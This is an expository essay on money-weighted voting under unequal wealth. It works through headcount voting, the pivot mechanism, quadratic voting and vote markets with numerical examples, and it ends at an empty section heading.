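# The case for and against money-weighted voting when wealth is unequal

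## The problem of intensity and the problem of wealth

Money-weighted voting is any rule for group decisions under which a person's influence rises with the money they spend, own or pay in tax. Under the familiar alternative, headcount voting, each person has one vote and the majority wins. The choice between them arises when a group must make a single decision that binds everyone. People can each buy the car they want, but a town either has a park in the centre or it doesn't. A headcount doesn't show how much each person cares. Money gives some indication, but it also reflects how much each person has, so it can mislead when some members are far richer than others.

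### Counting heads

*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a town voting on whether to spend tax money on a park. Ten thousand residents, including elderly people and families with young children, value the park at $100 each. Another 11,000 mildly prefer to keep the money, and each would be $2 worse off if the park were built. The opponents win by 11,000 to 10,000. The supporters miss out on $1,000,000 in benefits and the opponents avoid $22,000 in losses, so the town gives up a net gain of $978,000.

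The gap in this example is large, but the same problem arises with a much smaller one. With these numbers, the park is worth building if each supporter values it at more than $2.20, yet the majority would still vote it down.

The ballot doesn't record intensity, which is how much a person gains or loses in welfare from the decision. Political theorists have long worried about this. Kendall and Carey (1968) began *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* with two couples deciding after dinner how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only a mild preference, but the fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and cares a good deal. The friends can settle the matter by talking, because the other three can see that Mr. Smith is tired, but twenty-one thousand residents can't find out this way how much each of them cares.

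Losses under majority rule need not even out over many votes, even if everyone wins some of them. Posner and Weyl imagine a series of projects, each of which gives 100 to each of two groups and takes 300 from a third. Every project passes by majority. If the three groups take turns losing, then after three projects each has gained 200 and lost 300, which leaves everyone 100 poorer than if the town had done nothing.

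*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) distinguishes majority voting, which counts only which option each person ranks higher (ordinal preferences), from a welfare total, which adds up amounts of welfare. The two can agree, and the paper mentions a conjecture that voluntary turnout brings them closer because people with little at stake stay home. In the park vote, 1,001 opponents would have to stay home to change the result. Whether that many would do so depends on details missing from the example, such as how far away the polling station is and how many supporters also fail to vote.

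### Asking people how much they care

If a ballot doesn't record how strongly voters feel, the obvious remedy is to ask them. Some ancient assemblies did something similar. The Spartans voted by shouting, and judges in a nearby building, who could hear but not see them, decided which shout was louder. A small group that cared could outshout a larger, indifferent one, though people could also exaggerate how strongly they felt.

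Any modern version has the same problem. Suppose the town lets each resident give the park a score between −100 and +100, and builds it if the total is positive. With honest scores, the supporters contribute 1,000,000 points and the opponents take away 22,000, so the park goes ahead. But an opponent who writes −2 gives up most of her influence, and she could write −100 for free. If all the opponents do that, they take away 1,100,000 points and the park fails, because when everyone gives an extreme score, the result depends only on how many people are on each side.

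Asking people for dollar figures does not help if they don't have to pay them. Posner and Weyl point out that a person who would pay $10 for a project might as well say $20 or $100. Government agencies face this problem when they survey the public about the value of things without a market price, such as a clear sky. Respondents gain nothing by answering truthfully or thinking hard, and Posner and Weyl judge that such surveys yield little useful information.

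Could a cleverer rule get honest answers? For a single decision without payments, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, proved that it cannot, short of handing the decision to one person. In their model each person privately knows how much every option is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a set of numbers. The rule turns the reports into a choice, perhaps with the help of a lottery. They ask for two properties:

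- Efficiency: no other rule would raise someone's expected payoff without lowering someone else's.
- Truthfulness: each person does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

Only dictatorship is efficient and also makes honest reporting each person's best reply. The proof first shows that an efficient rule must always pick the option with the largest weighted sum of reported payoffs, for some fixed set of weights on people. Unless one person holds all the weight, somebody has a positive weight of at most one half. That person gains by reporting 1 for their favourite option and 0 for their least favourite, whatever their true payoffs, because exaggerating can change a close decision in their favour but never against them. The result holds for any number of people and options, even when people's preferences are correlated.

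Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a result by Azrieli and Kim (2014) that, when there are only two options and people's preferences are statistically independent, the best truthful rules are weighted majority rules. These rules respond only to which side each person is on. A group that wants honest answers to a single yes-or-no question and has ruled out payments is therefore more or less limited to counting how many people are on each side.

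A group with many decisions to make can account for how strongly people feel without using money. It can limit how often each person may claim to care a great deal, so that a strong claim on one issue leaves fewer for the others. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that linking many independent copies of a decision in this way can bring the results close to efficiency. The method doesn't help a town that is voting only on a single park.

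Constitutional devices do not supply the missing information either. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered an apathetic majority facing an intense minority. According to the reading notes at adambrown.info, he concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve this problem, including judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate. Such devices let certain minorities block policy, however little those minorities care about it.

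### What a payment measures

Having to pay money makes exaggeration costly within a single decision. A resident who offers $100 for the park, and must hand it over, has $100 less to spend on other things, so she has at least some reason not to claim a stake of $100 when her stake is $2. Markets for ordinary goods already work this way, since people who want something badly pay more for it, and having to pay keeps them from overstating how badly they want it. Posner and Weyl take this as their starting point for voting.

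How closely payments follow true stakes depends on how votes are priced. Posner and Weyl themselves reject a flat price of $1 a vote, because most people would expect their votes to make no difference and would buy none. Even if everyone paid with perfect honesty, there would still be a question about what the payments measure.

Some notation helps. Let u_i stand for person i's intensity, positive if they favour the proposal and negative if they oppose it. Let b_i stand for their marginal utility of money, which is the welfare they get from one more dollar. The usual assumption is that b_i falls as wealth rises, because a poor person spends an extra dollar on something more urgent than a rich person does. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give up in money to get the outcome they prefer:

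willingness to pay = u_i / b_i

That is the welfare at stake divided by the welfare they lose per dollar paid. The formula is accurate as long as the payment is small enough, relative to the person's wealth, that b_i hardly changes.

Suppose a teacher has $100,000, a surgeon has $1,000,000, and welfare grows with the natural logarithm of wealth. A 1% rise in wealth then adds the same welfare to anyone, rich or poor, and b_i is 1 divided by wealth. If both want the park equally, with u_i = 0.001 for each, the teacher would pay 0.001 × $100,000 = $100, while the surgeon would pay ten times as much, 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. (Solving the logarithms exactly gives $99.95 and $999.50.)

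The factor of ten comes from the logarithm. If b_i were inversely proportional to the square of wealth, the surgeon would offer about a hundred times as much as the teacher. Whatever the curve, an official who sees only a $1,000 offer can't tell whether it came from the surgeon or from another teacher who cares about ten times as much as the first.

### Two standards for a good decision

There are accordingly two totals that a group might want its voting rule to follow. The welfare criterion is to choose the option with the larger sum of u_i over everyone. The efficiency criterion is to choose the option with the larger total willingness to pay, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. If everyone had the same b_i the two would always agree. With unequal wealth they can disagree even in a group of four. Let three teachers favour a proposal and one surgeon oppose it, all with stakes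 of the same size:

welfare: 3 × 0.001 − 0.001 = +0.002; willingness to pay: 3 × $100 − $1,000 = −$700

The proposal passes the welfare criterion but fails the efficiency criterion. A vote with one ballot per person would also approve it, three to one, but the park example shows that such a vote can't be relied on to match the welfare criterion.

The $978,000 is a sum of money values, so it shows that the park is efficient. Whether the park also increases welfare depends on how rich its supporters are relative to its opponents. With logarithmic welfare, the park would reduce welfare only if the supporters were more than about 45 times as rich as the opponents, since $1,000,000 is about 45 times $22,000. Nothing about elderly people and young families suggests a gap like that, so the example still holds. If each opponent's stake had been $50, a wealth ratio of two would have been enough to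 reverse the result. Posner and Weyl concede that a small loss to people in deep poverty can outweigh a much bigger gain to very wealthy people.

In climate economics, the choice of criterion can change the recommended policy. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) estimated the best single global carbon price when no money passes from rich regions to poor ones, using RICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy that divides the world into regions. The standard method gives each region's welfare a weight that rises as its marginal utility of money falls, so that a dollar of damage counts the same in rich and poor regions. This is in effect the efficiency criterion. When Lang instead gave everyone's welfare equal weight, the carbon price for 2025 was about 15% higher.

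Africa accounts for most of the difference. It is the poorest region in the model, with the highest marginal damages from warming and the fastest population growth, and its preferred uniform price is more than twice that of the United States. Lang also proved that equal weights raise the uniform price if and only if poorer countries want a higher price than richer ones.

Lang compares the standard method to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal weights, roughly, to "one person, one vote". Under some simplifying assumptions, both methods set the price at an average of the prices the regions prefer, weighted by wealth under the standard method and roughly by population under the equal weights. The comparison to voting is helpful but loose, because a single region that wants a very high price raises the average but may not change the result of a majority vote.

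### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The sum of u_i only makes sense if the teacher's 0.001 and the surgeon's 0.001 are amounts of the same thing. This requires an interpersonal comparison of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (whether one person is at least as well off as another) from comparisons of units (how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss). The welfare criterion needs only comparisons of units, because adding a constant to someone's welfare under both options doesn't change which sum is larger.

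Many economists have doubted that comparing gains and losses between people means anything. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of social choice, held that one can meaningfully say only that a person is better off with one option than with another. Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include richer information about welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once gains and losses can be compared between people, adding them up becomes a possible way to rank options.

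Without a common unit, rescaling one person's welfare numbers can change whether a proposal passes, even though her choices stay the same. If we multiply all of the surgeon's welfare numbers by ten, her u_i becomes −0.01 and her b_i also rises tenfold, so she still offers $1,000 and makes every other choice as before. But the welfare sum for the group of four is now 0.003 − 0.01 = −0.007, and the proposal fails. We cannot tell from what she buys which set of numbers is right, so somebody has to judge that a given loss matters as much to her as to a teacher.

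The efficiency criterion also corresponds to a particular choice of welfare scale, even though dollars are already a common unit. If we rescale each person's welfare so that one more dollar adds the same amount for everyone, the welfare sum becomes the sum of willingness to pay. Supporters of the criterion can reply that they never meant to measure welfare. Critics answer that any rule for deciding who wins has to weigh people against one another, and that this one weighs them by what they can afford. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, but the two sides disagree about what the total is for.

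### Ways of letting money count

"Money-weighted voting" covers several quite different arrangements, and an objection to one may not touch another.

The state can sell votes on a particular question, so that people who pay more have more say on it. In the simplest version Posner and Weyl consider, residents buy as many votes as they like at $1 each, the money goes into the public budget, and the side with more votes wins. In quadratic voting, the version they favour, v votes cost v² dollars and the state returns the proceeds to the voters in equal shares.

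In a vote market, everyone starts with one vote and can trade votes with other voters for money. The total number of votes stays fixed. The money goes to the seller, so a person who cares little about a decision can be paid to stay out of it.

A rule can also assign votes according to wealth or tax. Voters then pay nothing extra to vote on a given question, and a large owner has the same weight on matters he cares about as on matters he doesn't. Such votes reflect intensity only to the extent that what people own corresponds to what they stand to gain or lose. Company shares combine features of this system and vote buying. Votes come with ownership, but an investor who wants more influence can buy more shares, which is why Posner and Weyl treat the company as a place where people already buy votes.

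Some economists want to put prices on votes because they accept the efficiency criterion, and others would let voters trade votes among themselves. An older idea is that votes should follow property, taxes or shares. Defenders of one person, one vote have two separate arguments against all of these arrangements. The first is that counting people may serve welfare better than counting money when the rich and the poor are on opposite sides. The second is that each citizen should be able to affect a decision as much as any other at a similar sacrifice, even if money-weighted voting produces good decisions. Another proposal is to give everyone the same number of voting credits, an artificial currency that buys only votes, so that people can show how much they care without drawing on their wealth.

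Part of this disagreement is moral, and evidence cannot settle it. But much of it depends on empirical questions: how far willingness to pay departs from welfare in an unequal society, how often rich and poor people want different things, and what people do when they can buy votes.

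## The efficiency case for putting a price on votes

Some economists want public decisions to follow the efficiency criterion, under which the side willing to pay more in total wins. Posner and Weyl want a town to choose its park much as a market allocates houses, which tend to go to the people who will give up the most for them.

One argument for the criterion is that an efficient decision leaves more to share. The park's supporters, for example, could pay every opponent $2 and still be $978,000 ahead. The criterion doesn't require them to do this, so most decisions will have losers. But if a town approves only projects like this one, and different people lose each time, nearly everyone should gain in the long run. The argument is weaker when the same people keep losing.

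An ordinary market can't supply the park. People who pay nothing can use it too, so each resident does better to let the others pay. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that no system of prices or questionnaires would solve this problem, because anyone could gain by misreporting what such a good was worth to them. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) reports that many economists concluded that looking for a solution was pointless. A few kept looking and found that the solution depends on how people pay.

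### Selling votes at a flat price

To show what goes wrong when the government sells votes at $1 each, Posner and Weyl imagine two people, Pro and Con, in a large population voting on a project. Pro would gain $1,000 from the project and Con would lose $50. Each extra vote shifts the chance of approval by one percentage point, at least at first.

A vote is then worth 1% of $1,000, or $10, to Pro, so she buys a lot of them. A vote is worth 50 cents to Con, so he buys none. If there are one Pro and thirty Cons, the Cons stand to lose $1,500 in total, more than Pro would gain. The project still goes ahead because only Pro bought votes.

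A lower price wouldn't help. Pro keeps buying as long as a vote is worth more to her than it costs, but each extra vote matters less as she gets further ahead. At $1 a vote, she stops when another vote raises the chance of approval by only a tenth of a percentage point, since a tenth of a percent of her $1,000 stake is $1. By then a vote is worth 5 cents to Con. At any flat price, the person with the largest stake keeps buying until votes are no longer worth the money to anyone else. Posner and Weyl report that game theorists have found under various assumptions that the person with the most intense preference decides for everybody. They consider this worse than majority rule.

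### The pivot mechanism

A better approach came out of the study of auctions. In 1961 William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder gets the item but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to bid less than the item is worth to her. Edward Clarke applied the same idea to public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves arrived at it independently. Clarke's papers were hard to read, and few economists noticed them until *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explained how his scheme worked.

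Under the pivot mechanism, each person states which option they prefer and how much they would pay to get it, and the option with the larger total wins. A person is pivotal if the other option would have won without their report. Each pivotal person pays an amount equal to the net loss that their report imposed on the others, and everyone else pays nothing.

Suppose Ann and Bob would each lose $1 from a proposal and Carol would gain $3. Their reported values add up to −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, so the proposal passes, although a headcount would have rejected it two to one. Without Carol, the total would have been −2 and the proposal would have failed, so she is pivotal and pays $2. Removing either Ann or Bob would have raised the total to +2, and the proposal would still have passed, so neither pays anything.

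Carol has no reason to lie. The other two reports add up to −$2, so any report above $2 gets her the proposal at a price of $2. Since it is worth $3 to her, an honest report gets her what she wants. If it were worth only $1.50, a report of $3 would make her pay $2 for it. Ann doesn't gain by exaggerating either. If she claims a loss of $4, the total falls to −$2 and she blocks the proposal, but she is now pivotal and has to pay $2 to avoid a loss of $1.

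Honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what the others will do. Kikuchi and Koriyama's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, since it covers only rules without payments. Tideman and Plassmann also mention a 1977 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, which shows that any rule that always picks the option with the larger total and makes honesty best in this strong sense must belong to the family of payment rules that Groves described. Anyone who wants both properties therefore more or less has to accept that family's drawbacks.

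One drawback is that the group can't share out the money. Suppose the three split Carol's $2 equally, at 67 cents each. Ann could then claim a loss of $1.90. The proposal would still pass, by 10 cents, but Carol would owe $2.90 and Ann's share would rise to 97 cents. If Bob did the same, the total would fall to −$0.80, the proposal would fail, and Ann and Bob would each owe $1.10. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the money must go to people outside the vote or be wasted, and they suggest that two communities could swap their proceeds.

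In a very small group, the waste can be larger than the benefit. Ann, Bob and Carol gain $1 between them from the proposal and lose $2 to outsiders, so as a group they would have been better off never considering it. In a large group, the waste hardly matters, because usually nobody is pivotal on a yes-or-no question. Tideman and Tullock also worked out the charges for choosing an amount of spending, where every voter can shift the result slightly. They estimated that if all US citizens voted on the federal budget this way, the charges would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. But when charges are this small, voters also have very little to gain from taking part.

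Collusion is a more serious problem. If Ann and Bob agree to claim losses of $10 each, the total is −10 − 10 + 3 = −17 and the proposal fails. Removing either claim alone would leave a total of −7, and the proposal would still fail, so neither Ann nor Bob is pivotal and neither pays anything. Carol misses out on $3 so that they can save $1 each. Neither of them has a reason to break the agreement. If Ann went back to an honest −1, the proposal would still fail and she would still pay nothing, although Bob would owe $2.

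Lalley and Weyl (2015), in *Quadratic Voting*, point out that one person who registers under two names can do the same thing alone. Tideman and Tullock knew that coalitions could distort the result, but suspected that their process was less vulnerable than most voting methods. That now looks too hopeful. Lalley and Weyl reported in 2015 that specialists in market design almost universally regarded the mechanism as useless in practice for collective decisions. However, Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried it in groups of 10 to 60 people and found it somewhat slow but otherwise not difficult to run.

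### Where the square comes from

The pivot mechanism is based on the principle that people should pay for the harm their influence does to others. Lalley and Weyl explain why this leads to a price based on squares. Suppose the town is deciding how large the park should be, and that without Carol the others would choose ten acres. At ten acres, a little more park is worth almost exactly what it costs them, so Carol does them very little harm if she pushes the size slightly above ten. Each additional acre harms them more than the one before. On a graph, the total harm is the area of a triangle, so pushing the size twice as far from ten acres does about four times as much harm.

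Theodore Groves and John Ledyard used quadratic pricing in 1977 for decisions about how much of a public good to provide, but they assumed that people knew one another's preferences, in which case many other pricing rules also work. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made a stronger argument in an unpublished 1980 paper, showing that if everyone takes the price of influence as given, only quadratic pricing leads to efficient amounts of public goods. Their voters paid in an artificial currency. Glen Weyl proposed quadratic pricing for yes-or-no decisions in 2012, at first without knowing of Hylland and Zeckhauser's work. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently suggested a closely related scheme.

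### Quadratic voting

Under the squared price of quadratic voting, one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

To see how many votes a person will buy, let w stand for her willingness to pay and p for the chance that one more vote changes the result. An extra vote is worth p × w to her. Since v votes cost v², the cost of buying slightly more rises at a rate of 2v per vote. She stops buying when the two are equal:

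2v = p × w, so v = p × w / 2

If p is the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to their willingness to pay. If opponents' votes and willingness to pay are counted as negative, the vote total is p/2 times the total willingness to pay, so the two totals always have the same sign and the side that would pay more wins. The government never learns what the decision is worth to any individual. If John buys sixteen votes and Sue buys eight, officials can infer that his stake is twice hers, but they can't tell how large either stake is without knowing p.

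The same rule fixes the problem with Pro and Con. If p is 1%, Pro buys five votes for $25. Con buys a quarter of a vote for about 6 cents, if the system allows fractions. Twenty Cons would exactly cancel her out, which is right, because twenty losses of $50 come to $1,000. Thirty Cons would beat her by 7.5 votes to 5. She still cares twenty times as much as any of them, but the rising price stops her from buying the decision outright.

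Posner and Weyl give a fuller example with thirty people: ten like Anne, ten like Bruce and ten like Carla. Everyone thinks an extra vote has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result.

| | Gain or loss from the project | Votes | Cost | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | +$1,600 | 8 for | $64 | $28 | +$1,564 |
| Bruce | −$800 | 4 against | $16 | $28 | −$788 |
| Carla | −$400 | 2 against | $4 | $28 | −$376 |

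The project passes by 80 votes to 60, and the group gains $4,000 overall. It would have failed by 20 to 10 if each person had one vote. The refund is $28, a third of the $84 that one Anne, one Bruce and one Carla spend in total.

Returning the money is harmless here because each person's bill depends only on the votes they buy, so Bruce can't raise Anne's bill. Under the pivot mechanism, Ann could raise Carol's by changing her own report. Bruce does get back a small share of his own payment, but this makes votes slightly cheaper for everyone by the same proportion.

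As compensation, though, the refund is small. Posner and Weyl suggest that people with weak preferences will be fully compensated even if they lose. In their example, a voter spends $9 on three votes and gets $10 back. The refund covers what she spent on votes, but not what she lost from the decision. If p is 1%, someone who buys three votes has a stake of $600, and she has only $1 left over to offset it. In the table, Carla loses $400 from the decision and gets back $24 more than she spent on votes.

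Posner and Weyl also apply the method to Proposition 8, the ban on same-sex marriage that California voters approved in 2008 by 52% to 48%. They suppose that a same-sex couple would have paid $100,000 for the right to marry, and a single gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender voter $20,000 for the option to marry later. That comes to $57 billion across the state. For the ban to be efficient, each of the roughly three million people who made up its margin among heterosexuals would have had to value the ban at $18,750, almost a third of the median household income.

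In this calculation, Posner and Weyl mistakenly multiply same-sex couples' share of households by the number of people in California instead of the number of households. With about 12.5 million households, the total is closer to $39 billion and the figure per supporter closer to $13,000. That is still more than a fifth of the median income, so their conclusion holds, although their starting dollar amounts are guesses. If those supporters had valued the ban at $6,000 each, and a vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, each would have bought three votes. Each opponent with a stake of $20,000 would have bought ten. The opponents would have won comfortably with half as many people as the supporters.

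One could object that nobody should have to outbid others for a right. Posner and Weyl reply that rights win recognition only when they have enough political or institutional support. They also concede that quadratic voting wouldn't have blocked the ban if the minority had been too small or too poor.

### Why the price has to be the square

Suppose that v votes cost v³ instead. A voter then stops buying when 3v² = p × w, so her votes rise with the square root of her stake. Someone who would pay $900 for a proposal buys only three times as many votes as each of four opponents who would pay $100 to stop it. She loses by four to three, although she would pay more than twice as much as all of them together. If the cost rises more slowly than the square of the number of votes, people with large stakes have too much influence. When v votes cost v to the power 1.5, for example, votes rise with the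 square of the stake. One person with a stake of $300 then outvotes four people with stakes of $100 by nine to four, although the four have a larger combined stake of $400.

In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) describe rules under which the cost of buying votes is the number bought raised to some power. As the power falls towards one, the price per vote becomes constant and the person with the largest stake decides everything. As it grows without limit, everyone buys about one vote, so the result is a headcount.

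They proved that only quadratic prices give the efficient result for every possible set of stakes, as long as voters agree on p. The proof constructs a counterexample to any other price. Under such a price, votes aren't always proportional to stakes, so a person with, say, triple the stake may buy more than triple the votes. If a large group of these people faces a group slightly more than three times as large whose members each have a single stake, the second group has more at stake in total, but the first buys more votes and wins. If people with triple the stake buy less than triple the votes, the counterexample instead makes the second group slightly less than three times as large, so it wins despite having less at stake.

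The words "every possible set of stakes" matter, because a group that meets only some of them may do well under other prices. Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms*, studied large societies in which people differ in wealth as well as in how much they care. They considered a broad class of rising prices and found that each one picks the side with the larger sum of

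(willingness to pay)^ρ, where ρ = 1 / (κ − 1)

Here κ is the elasticity of the cost when a person buys close to zero votes, meaning the percentage by which the cost rises if they buy 1% more. When the cost is the square of the number of votes, κ is 2, ρ is 1, and the sum is total willingness to pay. With a higher κ, the number of people on each side matters more and the strength of their preferences matters less.

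In a very large society everyone buys very few votes, so only the price's elasticity near zero matters. The square is therefore less special than Lalley and Weyl's theorem might suggest. Eguia and Xefteris give an example of a complicated trigonometric price that differs from the square almost everywhere but leads large societies to the same decisions, because its elasticity near zero is also 2.

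A price with the wrong elasticity may still produce the efficient result when one side cares much more than the other. Suppose a quarter of the population would pay 10 each for a proposal and the rest would pay 1 each to stop it. The proposal is efficient, and it passes whenever the elasticity κ is below about 3.1, so it also passes under a cubic price. Eguia and Xefteris checked a similar case numerically, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. With at least 10,000 people, quadratic voting chose the efficient option more than 99.9% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% for a headcount.

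Their result implies that payments shrink towards zero as the society grows, so a tight budget doesn't keep poor people from voting as they otherwise would. But the vote totals still reflect willingness to pay, so a rich person has more influence than a poor one who cares just as much.

### What happens in a large electorate

All of this assumes that an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result whoever casts it. In the table, the chance was 1 in 100 because Posner and Weyl chose that number. In a real vote it would depend on how many votes other people buy, and that depends on what chance they expect to have. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, worked out what happens when these expectations are correct. They make the following assumptions:

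- Each voter's willingness to pay is an independent draw from the same distribution. The distribution has an upper and a lower limit, and stakes close to either limit are possible.
- Voters know the distribution and their own stake, but not anyone else's.
- They care only about the decision and their money, and maximise their expected payoff. A dollar is worth the same to them however much they spend.
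- When the vote is very close, the outcome shifts gradually from one side to the other instead of jumping, as it might if a narrow result could lead to a recount.

They study equilibria in which no voter could do better by buying a different number of votes and people with the same stake buy the same number. They measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the efficient side always wins, to 1, when it always loses. They prove that expected inefficiency approaches zero in every such equilibrium as the number of voters, N, grows.

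In the simpler case, the average stake is zero and neither side starts with an advantage. Votes are then very nearly proportional to stakes. If each of N voters buys β votes per dollar of stake, most of the votes cancel out, and the total typically ends up about β√N away from zero. The chance that one more vote would change the outcome is then roughly 1/(β√N). Because β is proportional to this chance, β² is roughly proportional to 1/√N, and β shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4). If the electorate becomes 10,000 times larger, each person buys about a tenth as many votes.

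Now suppose that the average voter favours the proposal. With a large electorate, everyone can be almost certain that most of the money is on one side. Lalley and Weyl found that the reason people still pay for votes involves opponents with stakes near the extreme end of the distribution. If supporters bought very few votes, one such opponent could overturn the result alone at a price worth paying. Many opponents would then try it, which would give supporters a reason to buy more. If supporters bought so many votes that no opponent could ever afford to overturn the result, their extra votes would be pointless and they would cut back.

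The equilibrium lies between these two situations. Supporters buy just enough votes that only an opponent at the very edge of the distribution would find it worthwhile to outbid them all. Ordinary voters buy a number of votes that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the extremist buys a number that doesn't shrink at all. The chance that any particular voter is an extremist is of the order of 1/N², so the chance that the electorate contains one is about N times that, or of the order of 1/N. If there is one, the wrong side wins. Otherwise the right side almost certainly does. Inefficiency therefore falls in proportion to 1/N. (This pattern requires the outcome to shift fairly sharply near a tie.)

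This equilibrium is strange because ordinary voters spend money mainly to guard against a person who almost certainly doesn't exist. We shouldn't expect real voters to reason this way, and Lalley and Weyl report that participants in experiments instead buy too many votes, but roughly in proportion to their stakes.

The efficiency losses in the model are small for groups of any size. In an example based loosely on Proposition 8, with the two sides evenly balanced, Lalley and Weyl estimate inefficiency at about 4.5% for 101 voters and 0.0045% for 100,001. Their approximations are not very useful for groups of fewer than about 50 people, but inefficiency never exceeded 4% in the small groups for which Weyl computed equilibria directly. Posner and Weyl explain that small groups are harder because a person with an unusually large stake knows that she is in the group and the others don't, so they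 disagree about how likely a tie is.

The assumption that stakes have an upper limit matters more when wealth is unequal, because willingness to pay rises with wealth and a few people are very rich. Lalley and Weyl estimate that if extreme stakes are about as common as extreme incomes are in the United States, inefficiency falls only in proportion to 1/√N as the population N grows. Inefficiency could then still be several percent in a population of many thousands, but it would be negligible in one of millions.

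The efficiency case also assumes that voting takes no time or effort. A voter who buys v votes expects a benefit of v × p × w, which is 2v², and pays v², so she expects a net gain of v². Con buys a quarter of a vote and expects to gain about 6 cents. In a large electorate the typical gain is smaller still, and ten minutes filling in a form would outweigh it. Eguia and Xefteris note that if everyone faces the same fixed cost of taking part, only the people with the very highest willingness to pay will vote in a large society. The government could cover the cost or require a small random sample to take part. Eguia and Xefteris suggest the square root of the population as a possible sample size, which would be 1,000 people out of a million.

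### Paying the losers

The efficiency criterion is easier to defend if the winners actually compensate the losers. In *Social choice with transfers*, Curello and Jindani (2026) ask how much the winners should pay. In one example, a government must decide where to build a power plant serving two cities. Location A is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, while location B is worth 2 to city 1 and 4 to city 2. The total benefit is 10 at A and 6 at B, so the plant should go to A, even though city 2 would be better off with B.

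Curello and Jindani's solution gives each city the average of two amounts: the most it could get if only its own interests counted, and what it adds to the best total when it joins the other city. For city 1 these are 8 and 10 − 4 = 6, which average 7. For city 2 they are 4 and 10 − 8 = 2, which average 3. City 2 gets only 2 from the plant, so city 1 pays it 1. With more than two cities, the method averages what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Curello and Jindani proved that no other solution meets their six conditions, which include efficiency, treating everyone alike, and never harming a person because one of the options has become better for them.

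They assume that everyone's preferences are already known. If the government had to ask, city 2 could claim that location B was worth 6 to it instead of 4. The plant would still go to A, but city 2's amounts would now be 6 and 2, which average 4, and its compensation would double. Tideman and Tullock left losers without compensation because anyone who expects to lose and be paid for it gains by overstating the loss.

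## The case for letting voters buy and sell votes among themselves

Quadratic voting and the pivot mechanism leave most losers without compensation. In a vote market, people buy and sell votes before the majority decides, so those who give up their influence are paid for it.

The idea attracted many economists after James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put vote trading at the centre of their account of majority rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They mainly meant logrolling, in which legislators swap votes on one bill for votes on another. James Coleman suggested in 1966 that people might also exchange votes for money. Supporters hoped that trade would move votes towards the people who care most. Public-choice economists, who study politics with the tools of market economics, later complained that their profession neglected the subject. Anderson and Tollison (1988) remarked that economists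 who lecture on the harm done by missing prices tend to say nothing about the missing price of votes.

### Freiman's defence

In *Vote Markets*, Freiman (2014) gives four reasons for legalizing the sale of votes. The simplest is that both sides expect to gain. I sell my vote for $40 only if I would rather have the $40, and you buy it only if you would rather have the vote. A citizen who doesn't care who wins gives up nothing by selling.

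Freiman also argues that a market would let elections reflect how strongly voters care about the outcome, because a passionate 49.99% of voters could buy the few votes they need from people who barely prefer the other candidate.

The other two reasons concern liberty and consistency. The law already lets people vote selfishly, ignorantly or for openly racist candidates, so Freiman thinks the state needs a special reason to forbid them from selling their votes. It also lets a candidate promise subsidies to corn farmers to win their votes. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued that such promises and cash payments are both wrong, and that the promises are worse in one respect because taxpayers fund them. Freiman replies that if the promises are legal, the payments should be too.

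### People outside the trade

A vote sale can benefit the buyer and seller and still leave the group worse off. Freiman discusses an example from the economist Greg Mankiw, in which three voters decide whether to provide a public good that costs $9, funded by a $3 tax on each. The good is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to Ben or Carl. Ben and Carl vote it down, which is the efficient result. But if Andy can buy Ben's vote for $4, the proposal passes. Andy gains 8 − 3 − 4 = $1, Ben gains 4 − 3 = $1, and Carl, who had no part in the deal, loses $3.

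Freiman answers that ordinary politics harms bystanders too. If Andy had persuaded Ben instead of buying his vote, Carl would have paid the same tax. Even in a plain vote, if Andy and Ben each valued the good at $4, they would outvote Carl and spend $9 on something worth $8. Nobody wants to ban persuasion or voting for this reason. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks harm to a third party is enough to justify a ban, but it leaves the argument from mutual benefit much weaker. If Carl's loss can exceed what Andy and Ben gain, we can't tell whether a vote market helps the group without comparing its results with those of ordinary majority voting.

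The comparison with logrolling has the same weakness. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, retell an example that William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973. Three legislators vote on six bills. Without trading, all six pass and each legislator ends up 2 better off. But any two legislators can agree to defeat two of the bills, which leaves each of them 2 better off and the third 6 worse off. If all three pairs make such a deal, each legislator gains 4 from their own two deals and loses 6 from the deal between the other two. All six bills fail and everyone is back at zero, even though each deal was voluntary and benefited both legislators who made it.

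### Why ordinary prices don't work

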